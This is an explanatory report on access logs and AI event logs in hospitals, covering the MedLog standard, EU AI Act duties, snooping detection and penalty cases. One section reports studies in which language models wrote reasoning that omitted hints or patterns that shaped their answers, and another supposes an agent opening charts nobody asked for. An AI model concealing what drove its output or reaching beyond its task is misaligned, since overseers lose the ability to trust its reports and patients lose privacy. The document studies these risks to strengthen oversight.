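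The hospital should also record the erasure. A new entry can give the date, the rule that required the deletion and the position of the deleted entry, without repeating the patient's name. A supplier working for the hospital in Cairo would need such an entry anyway under Egypt's rules on erasure records.

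## Recording what an AI system did with a record

A complete, unaltered access log may not be enough for a hospital to explain a mistake by its AI assistant. Suppose the Ohio hospital postpones a wrist operation because the assistant's summary lists warfarin, which raises the risk of bleeding, but the patient has never taken it. The access log shows that someone opened the chart at 9:14. To explain the mistake, the hospital also needs to know which documents the assistant read, which model wrote the summary and what the summary said. An AI event log records these details each time a model runs.

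### One event in two logs

How much an access log shows about an AI assistant depends on how the supplier connected it. If the assistant works through a surgeon's login, the log might show the surgeon opening fourteen documents in one second. An investigator would guess that software had opened them but could not prove it. If the assistant uses one service account for the whole hospital, the log shows that software read the chart but not who asked it to. Even an entry that identifies both the software and the person who used it covers only what happened inside the record system, so it leaves out the summary, which the assistant writes elsewhere.

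Recording the model's version matters because suppliers update their models often. If a summary written for a surgeon includes a drug that isn't in the patient's record, and an update fixes the error the next day, staff who then try to reproduce it will fail and may wrongly conclude that the surgeon misread the summary.

In October 2025, Noori and colleagues first posted MedLog, a proposed standard for AI event logs. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol computers use to send event records to a central server. MedLog creates one record with nine fields each time a model runs. The table shows how the warfarin summary might appear in an access log with a service account and in a MedLog record.

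| MedLog field | Access log entry | AI event log |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 2 December 2026, 09:14:07 | The same time, event 5521, run 880, and the version of MedLog |
| Model instance | Nothing | Summary model 4.2, with a link to its model card |
| User identity | Account "chart-assistant" | Chart assistant, called by Surgeon 358 |
| Target identity | Patient 70412 | Patient 70412 |
| Inputs | "Chart opened" | The instruction to the model and pointers to 14 documents, including discharge letter 3307 |
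| Internal artifacts | Nothing | The passages the software selected from those documents |
| Outputs | Nothing | A pointer to the summary, which lists warfarin |
| Outcomes | Nothing | Hospital postponed the operation at 10:05 |
| User feedback | Nothing | Surgeon marked the summary as wrong at 11:20 |

With the second log, an investigator can open letter 3307. If it lists warfarin, the assistant copied an error already in the record, and the hospital should correct the letter before anyone else relies on it. If none of the 14 documents mentions warfarin, the model generated it without a source, and the supplier needs to fix the fault.

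MedLog's "internal artifacts" field holds material that the system produces while working out an answer, such as retrieved passages, uncertainty estimates or written reasoning. This field is optional. The target field is also optional, because some models do not produce output about a particular patient or case.

### How the software builds a record

The software assembles each MedLog record from several messages:

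1. When the model starts, the software sends the header, model, user, target and inputs, and gives the event a number.
2. When the model finishes, the software adds the output and any internal artifacts under the same number.
3. Hours or days later, other messages can add what happened to the patient and what the clinician thought of the output.

The software sends the first message without waiting for an answer, so a run that crashes still leaves a record. It can write to the log's collection point but not read from it. Logging should happen in the background so that a slow log server never delays a sepsis alarm.

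A hospital can start recording AI use without waiting for suppliers to rebuild their products. If all calls to AI models pass through one gateway on its network, the gateway can create the records. The gateway can record only what passes through it, so if the supplier's server forwards the chart to another company's model, the hospital needs the supplier's logs to learn what that model did. MedLog also does not record a doctor's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone.

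Links between events matter most when several AI agents share a task. Suppose the surgeon asks whether the patient is ready for the operation. A main agent (event 1) sends one agent to check medications (event 2) and another to check laboratory results (event 3). The medication agent then calls a model to read the discharge letter (event 4). All four events share a run number, and event 2 is recorded as the parent of event 4. An investigator can use these links to trace the word "warfarin" in the final answer back to the letter.

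Noori and colleagues acknowledge that a single model run can be hard to identify in such a system, because an agent may split up a task, query several tools and change its own memory along the way. They leave a full demonstration with agents to future work.

### What four deployments found

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog with four quite different models:

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
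|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern model, called BEACON, recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes. Doctors had complained that its alarms often went off just after a patient arrived. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure and those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to tell them apart. The hospital stopped sending these early alarms to doctors. That was reasonable, since doctors already watch new arrivals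 closely, but the records don't show whether it was safe.

The other main finding in Bern was a fault that nobody had noticed at the bedside. BEACON relies partly on blood tests for lactate, which rises when the circulation fails. In predictions made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to associate infrequent testing with lower risk, because doctors order fewer tests when they are less worried. A doctor could therefore be reassured by a falling score that only reflected a lack of recent tests.

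The developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a small effect, but their evaluation left out times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when old results do the most damage. The event log included those times because it recorded every prediction and the age of the data used to make it.

Linking predictions to outcomes also let the researchers compare BEACON's performance across groups of patients. They measured how well it ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For circulatory failure, BEACON scored 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. For respiratory failure, it scored 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or over.

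It was harder to tell whether the alarms changed what doctors did. Within four hours of a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% after similar moments without an alarm. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarm. A log records the order of events but not their causes. A randomised trial of the alarms is under way in Bern, which is a better way to test whether they help patients.

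The other deployments exposed different weaknesses:

- In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, probably because the training data contained few recovering patients. The software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so a patient whose decline the model missed entirely would have left no record of the miss.
- In San Diego, a language model answered each question seven times and the system took the majority answer. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Agreement isn't accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer seven times.
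- In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, and they missed 58.5%. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the records, so an overall score would have hidden the error. The model also became less accurate during severe weather.

These results are good evidence that hospitals can log models at very different scales and find faults that earlier tests missed. They are weaker evidence that logging improves care, because MedLog's designers also ran the deployments, two of the deployments were small, and none compared patients in hospitals with and without such logs.

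### Sampling and retention

MedLog allows a short record for routine monitoring and a detailed one for reconstructing a particular run. Hospitals can keep everything, but Noori and colleagues suggest saving full details during a pilot and after each major update. At other times, a hospital could save details for a random sample of runs and for runs that look risky. It could also delete the details sooner than the summaries.

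Random sampling needs little storage but is slow to find rare faults. The Bern model ran about 1,960 times a day, so a fault affecting one run in 1,000 would occur about twice a day. A hospital that saved details for a random 1% of runs would record an example about once every seven weeks. Saving details only for runs that look risky would find some faults faster but miss those in runs that look normal, such as a reassuring score based on yesterday's blood test.

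Sampling is also unreliable for investigating an individual patient's complaint. If the patient with the postponed operation complains, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of omitting the details of that run. A hospital should therefore keep a short record of every run that could affect care, including the model's version, the person or software that called it, pointers to its inputs, and its output. It can then sample the bulkier material, such as retrieved passages and written reasoning.

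### Whose authority an agent uses

At minimum, MedLog's user field identifies the software that called the model. That would be enough to find a technical fault but not to hold anyone responsible, so the protocol recommends also recording the people and other programs that led to the call, where possible.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides this chain into five levels: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it calls, and the tools they use. In the warfarin example, these would be the surgeon, the hospital, the chart assistant, the medication agent and the record server. The review found few documented systems that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person challenge it afterwards.

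A good log records which agent acted separately from whom it was acting for. The medication agent should prove its identity with its own credential, such as a secret key. It should also carry proof that Surgeon 358 asked for this task through the chart assistant. Without that proof, the log could not show whether anyone with a right to see the chart had asked for the task.

Permission should stay the same or shrink as one agent passes work to another. The surgeon can open the whole chart, the assistant may get access to one patient for one task, and the medication agent needs only the drug list and relevant letters. If the log records the permission at each step, an investigator can see where an agent received too much access.

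An AI agent may exist for only a few seconds, so its credential should expire when the task ends. The hospital must still record which agent held the credential, or nobody will be able to interpret the credential's number in the log later. A sepsis alarm runs on a schedule, without a clinician asking for each check, so its log entries could name the scheduled job and the manager who approved it instead of a requesting clinician.

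The name in a log entry is only as reliable as the method used to assign it. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) tested a clinical multi-agent system and found that its ledger was reliable only when each agent's identity came from that agent's credentials.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require event logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 12*. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

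The article lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, such as facial recognition. The supplier of a sepsis alarm has to work out what to log. A list of the times the alarm ran would hardly be enough, because nobody could spot a dangerous pattern in it. But the article does not clearly require the log to include every input or the name of the nurse who received the warning.

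Article 19 of the Act, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the supplier (the "provider") to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs that the hospital (the "deployer") controls. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. If all the logs are on the supplier's servers, the hospital may have nothing to keep, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

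Six months is short for medicine, because French patients generally have ten years after their condition stabilises to claim for a medical injury. The Lyon hospital may therefore have good reason to keep a brief record of each run for much longer, though it would have to justify the period under the GDPR.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to act on problems they find. If the Lyon hospital found that its alarm gave falsely reassuring scores, and had reason to think that normal use put patients at risk, it would have to inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the alarm.

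A health AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two main ways. First, it can be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for all but some of the lowest-risk devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The sepsis alarm would very probably be high-risk for this reason. Second, a system can have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by priority. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without making any clinical assessment. A system that does make a clinical assessment can be high-risk in both ways.

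Osborne Clarke report that tools that only manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls are outside the emergency category. The status of a chart summary is less clear. It may be neither a medical device nor on the list if it only condenses the record, but it could become a device if the supplier advertises it as a way to choose treatments, because classification depends on the intended purpose.

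Suppliers also need to be careful about combining functions, because under the Commission's draft guidelines several AI systems that form one larger system may count as a single system. If the assistant had a module for ranking emergency patients, its chart summaries could also be classed as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft extends this approach to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026.

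None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an already adopted part of the Digital Omnibus. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for purposes listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

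The device industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical-device law alone, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the new obligations apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A supplier could therefore launch a sepsis alarm in July 2028 and sell it for years without the required logs. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals. A hospital that wants logs sooner should make them a condition of purchase.

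### What the logs cost

An AI event log can contain far more of a patient's chart than an access log does, because a prompt to a language model may include whole psychiatric notes. Noori and colleagues recommend storing pointers to the data instead of copies, as Bern did.

A log can point to entries in the chart instead of copying them only if the record system keeps old versions. If the assistant reads the medication list at 9:14 and a nurse corrects it at 9:40, a pointer to the current list will not show what the assistant read. The hospital also has to save any text that exists nowhere else, such as the instructions the software added to the prompt. The log needs the same protection as the chart, including a record of who opens it.

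Storage is a more serious problem for AI logs than for access logs. Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital could produce gigabytes or even terabytes of AI logs a day. At one terabyte a day, the AI log would take less than three days to exceed the size of six years of the access log in the earlier example. Using pointers, compressing the logs and keeping details for less time would reduce the storage needed considerably. A small clinic could begin by recording only the header, the model and the output.

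Clinicians may reasonably worry that managers will use the logs to watch them. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored". Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, possibly because the decline was already obvious. A manager who ranked staff by how many alerts they ignored could punish good judgement, and staff might click on every alert to improve their numbers.

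*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many failures come from how people delegate to an AI system, oversee it and correct it. That is a good reason to record whether a nurse saw a sepsis alarm and what the nurse did next. But recording more about nurses also increases the need for rules on who may see those records.

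A hospital could use combined figures for routine monitoring and examine an individual's entries only after an incident or a specific complaint. Clinicians should help write those rules. Before subjecting workers to a high-risk system at work, European hospitals must also tell them and their representatives. Logs can also protect staff. If the surgeon postponed the operation because the summary listed warfarin, the event log is the best evidence that the surgeon acted on what the assistant had written.

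Hospitals may fear that the same evidence will help patients sue them. A log might show that an alarm went off at 2:00 and nobody came until 5:00, but not that the nurse was resuscitating someone in the next room. It might also show that managers kept using the model after learning that it worked less well for women.

Noori and colleagues suggest keeping AI outputs that influence care in the EHR and storing only pointers to them in MedLog, so that the log stays outside the legal medical record. This is sensible for privacy but gives limited protection in court. An American court can order a hospital to produce relevant documents whether or not they belong to the medical record, and can penalise it for destroying them when it expects a lawsuit. Patients may also have a right to a copy of the log, even if the hospital calls it a "technical log", because under HIPAA that right covers records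 used to make decisions about patients.

Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason not to keep logs, because they could also show that hospital staff responded properly or that the supplier's model was at fault. Staff could be judged unfairly in hindsight, but the hospital can reduce that risk by letting them add a brief reason when they override an alarm. If the log shows that managers ignored a known fault, the patient should be able to use it as evidence.

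### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a MedLog record can include it. For the warfarin summary, the model might have written that the discharge letter listed the drug and that the surgeon would need to know. The model generated this reasoning too, so it may not accurately explain why the summary includes warfarin. The model may have listed the drug mainly because so many patients with the same heart condition take it.

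A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a hospital cannot tell from the log whether the reasoning is complete. Some model companies also provide only a summary of the reasoning.

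Written reasoning can still give an investigator a lead, such as a mention of letter 3307. The investigator can test that lead by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. Because a language model may answer differently each time, the hospital could run the same version of the model twenty times with the letter and twenty times without it. If warfarin appears in every summary with the letter and in none without it, the letter very probably caused the mistake.

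The Bern researchers found the problem with old blood tests in a similar way, by comparing thousands of predictions with the data behind them. BEACON produces no written reasoning. To repeat a run, however, a hospital needs the exact inputs and settings, and the supplier must still have the old version of the model. The contract should require the supplier to keep each version available for testing for as long as the hospital keeps its logs.

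## Finding improper access in the logs

Suppose a receptionist at the Ohio hospital looks up a neighbour's chart. The access log records the lookup, but nothing happens unless someone reads the entry. HIPAA requires hospitals to review their logs regularly, yet a large hospital can produce millions of entries a week, nearly all of them legitimate.

There is good evidence that acting on log entries changes behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre, where a monitoring system detected 444 employees opening records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had noticed the access, and took no action on the other 225 until the trial ended. Only 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without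 permission again during those months, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells such monitoring. The paper also calls the trial "nonrandomized" while reporting that the hospital chose whom to warn at random, so it is unclear how comparable the groups were. Still, the difference is very large. It shows that a prompt warning stops most people who have looked once from looking again, but not that the existence of a log deters anyone from looking the first time.

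### Complaints, simple rules and anomaly scores

The oldest method is to wait for a complaint. For example, a patient suspects that her former husband, who works at the hospital, has read her chart, and a privacy officer checks every log entry for that patient. This takes little time, but it depends on the patient suspecting something.

Hospitals can also program simple rules. Imprivata (2015), which sells access-monitoring software, describes rules that flag an employee who opens the record of someone with the same surname, a colleague in the same department or a neighbour. These rules produce many false alarms. A nurse called Smith would trigger one with every patient called Smith, and treating a colleague would trigger one too, though hospital staff often go to their own hospital when they are ill. The rules also miss obvious cases, such as an employee who opens the record of a former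 husband with a different surname and address.

Another common rule puts celebrities on a watch list, but ordinary people can suddenly become newsworthy. In England, the NHS dismissed 11 staff and warned 14 others for looking at records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026). About 40 staff at a hospital in Cambridgeshire opened the records of a seriously injured child without proper justification. A watch list would help in such cases only if someone added the patient within hours.

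With machine-learned anomaly detection, software learns what normal access looks like and gives unusual entries a high score, so it doesn't need a rule for each situation. One version borrows a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It predicts which patients' records a user would open, based on the habits of similar users, and flags access that doesn't match. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) notes that an early system of this kind relied on past data from a single site and did not account for the time of day or the user's affiliation.

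An access can be unusual but proper, as when a specialist consults on another ward for the first time. A ward nurse who improperly opens the chart of a friend on the same ward may not stand out at all. A score such as 0.97 also doesn't help the privacy officer decide what to ask the nurse.

### Explanation-based auditing

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, approached the problem from the other side. Most people who open a chart have a reason, and the hospital's own database usually contains evidence of it. If software can find the reasons for most accesses, staff can concentrate on the rest. It works like this:

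1. The software takes one log entry, which names a user, a patient and a time.
2. It searches the hospital's data for a link between that patient and that user. The simplest is an appointment with the doctor who opened the chart.
3. If there is no direct link, it tries longer ones. The patient may have had an appointment with a doctor who works with this nurse, or a doctor may have ordered an X-ray that this radiologist read.
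4. It also checks whether the same user has opened the same chart before.
5. If it finds a link, it marks the entry as explained and can state the reason in a sentence, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave".
6. A reviewer examines the entries that remain unexplained.

The link has to connect the patient to the particular user who opened the chart. The neighbour's appointment with someone else at the hospital does not explain why the receptionist opened the neighbour's chart.

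Each type of link is a template, essentially a database query with blanks for the patient and the user. An administrator can write the templates or let the software look for them. The software starts with short links, extends them one step at a time, and keeps those that explain at least a set share of the log (1% in the tests). The administrator then rejects any that make no sense.

Hospital databases often do not record who works with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log by clustering staff who opened the same patients' charts. One group was mostly cancer centre staff. Another covered psychiatric care and included medical students on rotation there, whose department code identified them only as students.

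A test of the method used a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses explained 90% of the log entries. Adding working groups raised the figure for the final day to more than 94%.

Those percentages are inflated because most entries were repeat visits to a chart the user had already opened. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of accesses in which a user opened a patient's chart for the first time that week. Much of this gap came from nurses' accesses, since appointments usually name only the doctor. After the researchers added working groups and medication, laboratory and radiology orders, the software explained about 73% of first accesses on the final day.

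The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital. These staff had good reasons to open charts, but the data did not record those reasons. An unexplained access is therefore a reason to ask why someone opened the chart, but it is not by itself evidence of snooping.

### Where explanations can mislead

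The researchers had no confirmed cases of snooping to test the method on, so they generated fake accesses by pairing users and patients at random. Real snoopers look up people they know, including colleagues and patients on their own wards, and the software is much more likely to find an innocent link in these cases than in random pairs. The test therefore probably overstates how well the method would separate snooping from proper access.

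The software sometimes found explanations for random fake accesses too. With one setting for the size of the working groups, about 93% of the first accesses it explained were real. When the researchers added medication, laboratory and radiology orders, the share that were real fell to 66%. More data let the software explain more proper accesses, but also gave it more ways to explain improper ones.

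Treating an employee's earlier access to a chart as an explanation for later access creates another loophole. In the email trial, Jiang and colleagues counted 326 further violations by employees who had received no warning. Of these, 313 (96%) involved the same patient as before, so a rule that accepts any repeat access would have excused them. An obvious remedy is to accept repeat access only if the first access had its own explanation.

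There can also be too many remaining entries to read. If software explained 94% of Michigan's 4.5 million weekly accesses, 270,000 would be left. At one minute each, checking them would take about 112 full-time reviewers. Reviewers could reduce the work by checking each pair of user and patient once, since the log averaged nine accesses per pair, and they could start with the most suspicious pairs.

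A follow-up paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013), used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses. A cancer diagnosis, for example, could help explain why an oncology nurse opened a chart. Fabbri also founded a company, Maize Analytics, to sell the method. The company's slides, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (Internet2), put the share of accesses filtered automatically at 95–98%. That is the developer's own figure, and it does not measure how many improper accesses the software filters out along with the proper ones.

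In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri says that a doctor may see a patient and write the note 24 hours later. Software that checks the log immediately could flag the doctor because there is no note yet, so it should check such entries again before anyone investigates.

Recent research has not settled how well these methods work. The 2026 paper *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* describes a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal accesses and flags those it reconstructs badly. The paper acknowledges that tests on real audit logs are rare, and that researchers have paid little attention to false alarms or to how detectors lose accuracy as working patterns change. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested explanation-based auditing on confirmed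 snooping. A hospital could test its own system by asking a few staff to open the charts of colleagues who have agreed to take part, then counting how many of those accesses the system flags.

### Why most alerts are false

Improper access is rare compared with proper access, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log has a million accesses and 100 are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

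100 × 90% = 90 true alerts

999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alerts

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9% of alerts are real

A privacy officer would investigate about 111 proper accesses for every improper one. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one proper access in 11,000.

Now suppose the hospital first removes every access that its software can explain. The software explains 95% of the proper accesses and wrongly explains 20% of the improper ones, which leaves about 50,000 proper and 80 improper accesses for the same detector to examine. The detector might still wrongly flag 1% of the proper ones, but accesses without an obvious reason are probably stranger than average, so the table also shows the result if it flags 5%.

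| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Work at ten minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| Explanations first, 1% wrongly flagged | 72 | 500 | 12.6% | 95 hours |
| Explanations first, 5% wrongly flagged | 72 | 2,500 | 2.8% | 429 hours |

The combination saves work but misses 28 improper accesses, while the detector alone misses 10. Using the combination is probably worthwhile if the hospital would otherwise ignore most of its alerts, but the hospital should still investigate complaints without relying on the software's explanations.

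Checking entries at random is no substitute, because a random sample of 1,000 entries from this log would have only about a 10% chance of including any improper access.

The true rate of improper access may be below 100 per million. The centre in the email trial confirmed 774 improper accesses in seven months, which would be about six per million if it was as busy as Michigan's system. This comparison between two hospitals is rough, and the monitoring may have missed many cases, but a lower rate would make false alerts an even bigger problem.

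### Penalties for unread logs and excessive access

Regulators in the United States and the Netherlands have penalised several hospitals after staff or former staff misused records.

| Hospital | Penalty | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Healthcare System, Florida (2017) | $5.5 million | Unread logs, and a login that should have stopped working |
| Haga Hospital, The Hague (2019) | €460,000, later €350,000 | Logs rarely read without a request, and weak login checks |
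| OLVG, Amsterdam (2021) | €440,000 | Logs read too rarely, and weak login checks |
| Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington State (2023) | $240,000 | Excessive access |
| Montefiore Medical Center, New York (2024) | $4.75 million | Inadequate procedures for recording and reviewing activity |
| BayCare, Florida (2025) | $800,000 | Excessive access and unread logs |

Memorial is the clearest American case of unread logs. Someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), Memorial had failed to review its activity records regularly, although it had identified this danger in its own risk analyses from 2007 onwards. The settlement covered 115,143 people.

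At Yakima, 23 security guards in the emergency department used their own logins to open 419 patients' records, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*. The investigation followed a breach report. Better log review would have caught the guards sooner, but the more basic problem was probably that their logins could open so many charts. Narrower permissions could have prevented the snooping.

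In the BayCare case, a patient complained in 2018 that a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her chart. HHS (2025) traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical worker at a doctor's practice that shared patients with BayCare. It found potential failures to restrict access and to review activity records. BayCare settled more than six years after the complaint, without admitting liability.

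Missing logs were not clearly the deciding factor in any of the six cases. Montefiore comes closest, because HHS (2024) faulted it for lacking procedures to "record and examine" activity. An employee had opened 12,517 patients' records over six months in 2013 and sold some of the information to identity thieves, according to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Largest Civil Monetary Penalty Imposed Since 2021*. Inside Privacy's *HHS Settles Malicious Insider Cybersecurity Investigation for $4.75 Million* reports that Montefiore found out only after an alert in 2015. Since investigators could count the records, some trace of the access must have survived.

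The Haga case began when staff looked at the file of a Dutch reality television star. The hospital reported that 197 employees had access to it, 100 of them unlawfully, according to Taylor Wessing's *First Dutch GDPR fine for failing to ensure security of patient files*. The Dutch data protection authority found that in 2018 the hospital had examined logs only when patients or employees asked, apart from one check of the star's file. The authority held that adequate security under the GDPR requires regular, systematic log review, according to Osborne Clarke. Enforcement Tracker shows that a court reduced the hospital's fine in 2021.

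The OLVG fine showed that hospitals need to check their access logs as well as keep them. The hospital's software automatically logged who opened which file, but staff did not check the log often enough for unauthorised access, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*. According to Enforcement Tracker, working students were among those who could open patients' files.

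American regulators seem to have issued no penalties for snooping in patient records in 2026. *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities* (NetSec.News, 2026) reports six financial penalties early in the year, but the four cases it describes involved ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, has been more active on snooping. On 12 November 2026 it wrote to more than 200 health leaders asking for their personal assurance that they control access to records and monitor it effectively. *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (ICO, 2026) reports that the regulator had assessed more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations since January. That figure almost certainly understates the problem, because a hospital that never reads its logs will find few cases to report.

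The ICO has prosecuted only 16 healthcare staff for such offences in the last decade. A curious nurse therefore has more reason to fear an employer who reads the log than a court. The employer can also act much faster. The emails in the American trial went out the same night, whereas HHS took years to settle with BayCare, Memorial and Montefiore.

### When software opens the charts

Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on accesses by AI agents. How AI agents would affect log review therefore has to be inferred from how the methods work and from the figures for human staff.

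If the hospital's sepsis alarm checked 500 inpatients every five minutes and the system logged each check, it would add about a million entries a week. Michigan's 12,000 users produced 4.5 million entries. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the alarm's checks would add about 10,000 false alerts a week.

But most of these entries would be easy to explain. The alarm is meant to read a few kinds of data about current inpatients, so one template could cover all its normal activity. If the alarm's account opened a psychiatric note or the record of someone who went home last month, the hospital should investigate at once. Software with a narrow function may therefore be easier to monitor than a doctor, whose work varies from day to day.

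The chart assistant is harder to monitor because it opens whatever its users ask about. Opening fourteen documents in a second would be unusual for a surgeon but normal for the assistant, so an anomaly detector needs separate baselines for surgeons and the assistant. The supplier's next update could change how the assistant searches. That might set off thousands of false alerts, or a detector that keeps learning from recent activity might start to classify a fault as normal.

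AI accounts could also weaken explanation-based auditing. If an assistant had already opened most of a hospital's charts, the repeat-access rule would explain any later access to them. The assistant could also distort the working groups, because the software infers them from shared patients and the assistant shares patients with almost everyone. In the Michigan test, putting all staff in a single group explained 81% of first accesses on the final day, but it also explained many more of the fake ones. Hospitals should leave AI accounts out when they calculate the groups.

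A user can also snoop through an AI agent. If a receptionist asks the agent about a neighbour's test results, the auditing software should look for a link between the receptionist and the neighbour. It can do this only if the log names the receptionist.

A broader question could hide whose record the user wanted. Suppose the receptionist asks which patients from Mill Lane came in with an overdose this year. The assistant might search thousands of records to answer, and the access log would not show which one the receptionist cared about. An AI event log would show this if it kept the question and the answer. Snooping through an assistant could then be easier to prove than ordinary snooping, because the user has typed out what they wanted to know.

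An agent might also open charts that nobody asked it to open, perhaps while looking for similar cases. A warning email would not help, since the evidence for such warnings comes from people who know their employer is watching. The hospital would have to narrow the agent's permissions or get the supplier to correct the fault. It should act quickly, because one faulty agent could open more charts in a night than a snooping employee could in a year.

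A language model might eventually help with the review by reading notes written around the time of an unexplained access and finding, for example, that a nurse from the intravenous team had inserted a line that afternoon. This could clear many of the entries that the Michigan software could not explain. It would also give another AI system access to private notes, so the hospital should let the model read only those notes and should log which ones it opens.

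## The patient's right to learn who has seen the record

A hospital's auditing software may have no record that a receptionist lives next door to a patient, or that a nurse used to be married to one. The patient knows these things and could often spot an improper access quickly if the hospital showed them the log. Countries differ on whether hospitals must do so.

### The nurse in I v Finland

*I v. Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerns a nurse whose name the court kept secret. She worked in the eye clinic of a public hospital from 1989 to 1994. She had HIV and had been a patient at the hospital's infectious disease clinic since 1987. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At that time, hospital staff could freely open the patient register, which showed diagnoses. That summer, after she told her doctor of her suspicions,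 the hospital allowed only the clinic treating a patient to open that patient's record, and it registered her under a false name.

In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had read her record, but the hospital could not tell them. Its system kept only the five most recent viewings of a record, listed the department and not the person, and deleted even these entries once the file went back to the archives. She sued. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the record unlawfully. It ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

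The European court ruled unanimously that Finland had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It did not find that a colleague had read the file. Article 8 also obliges states to take active steps to protect private life, and Finland had failed to do so, for these reasons:

1. Finnish law already required the hospital to secure its records against unlawful access, and the hospital had not complied.
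2. The Finnish courts had made the nurse prove a link between the poor security and the spread of the news. This overlooked the fact that the hospital's own record-keeping was deficient.
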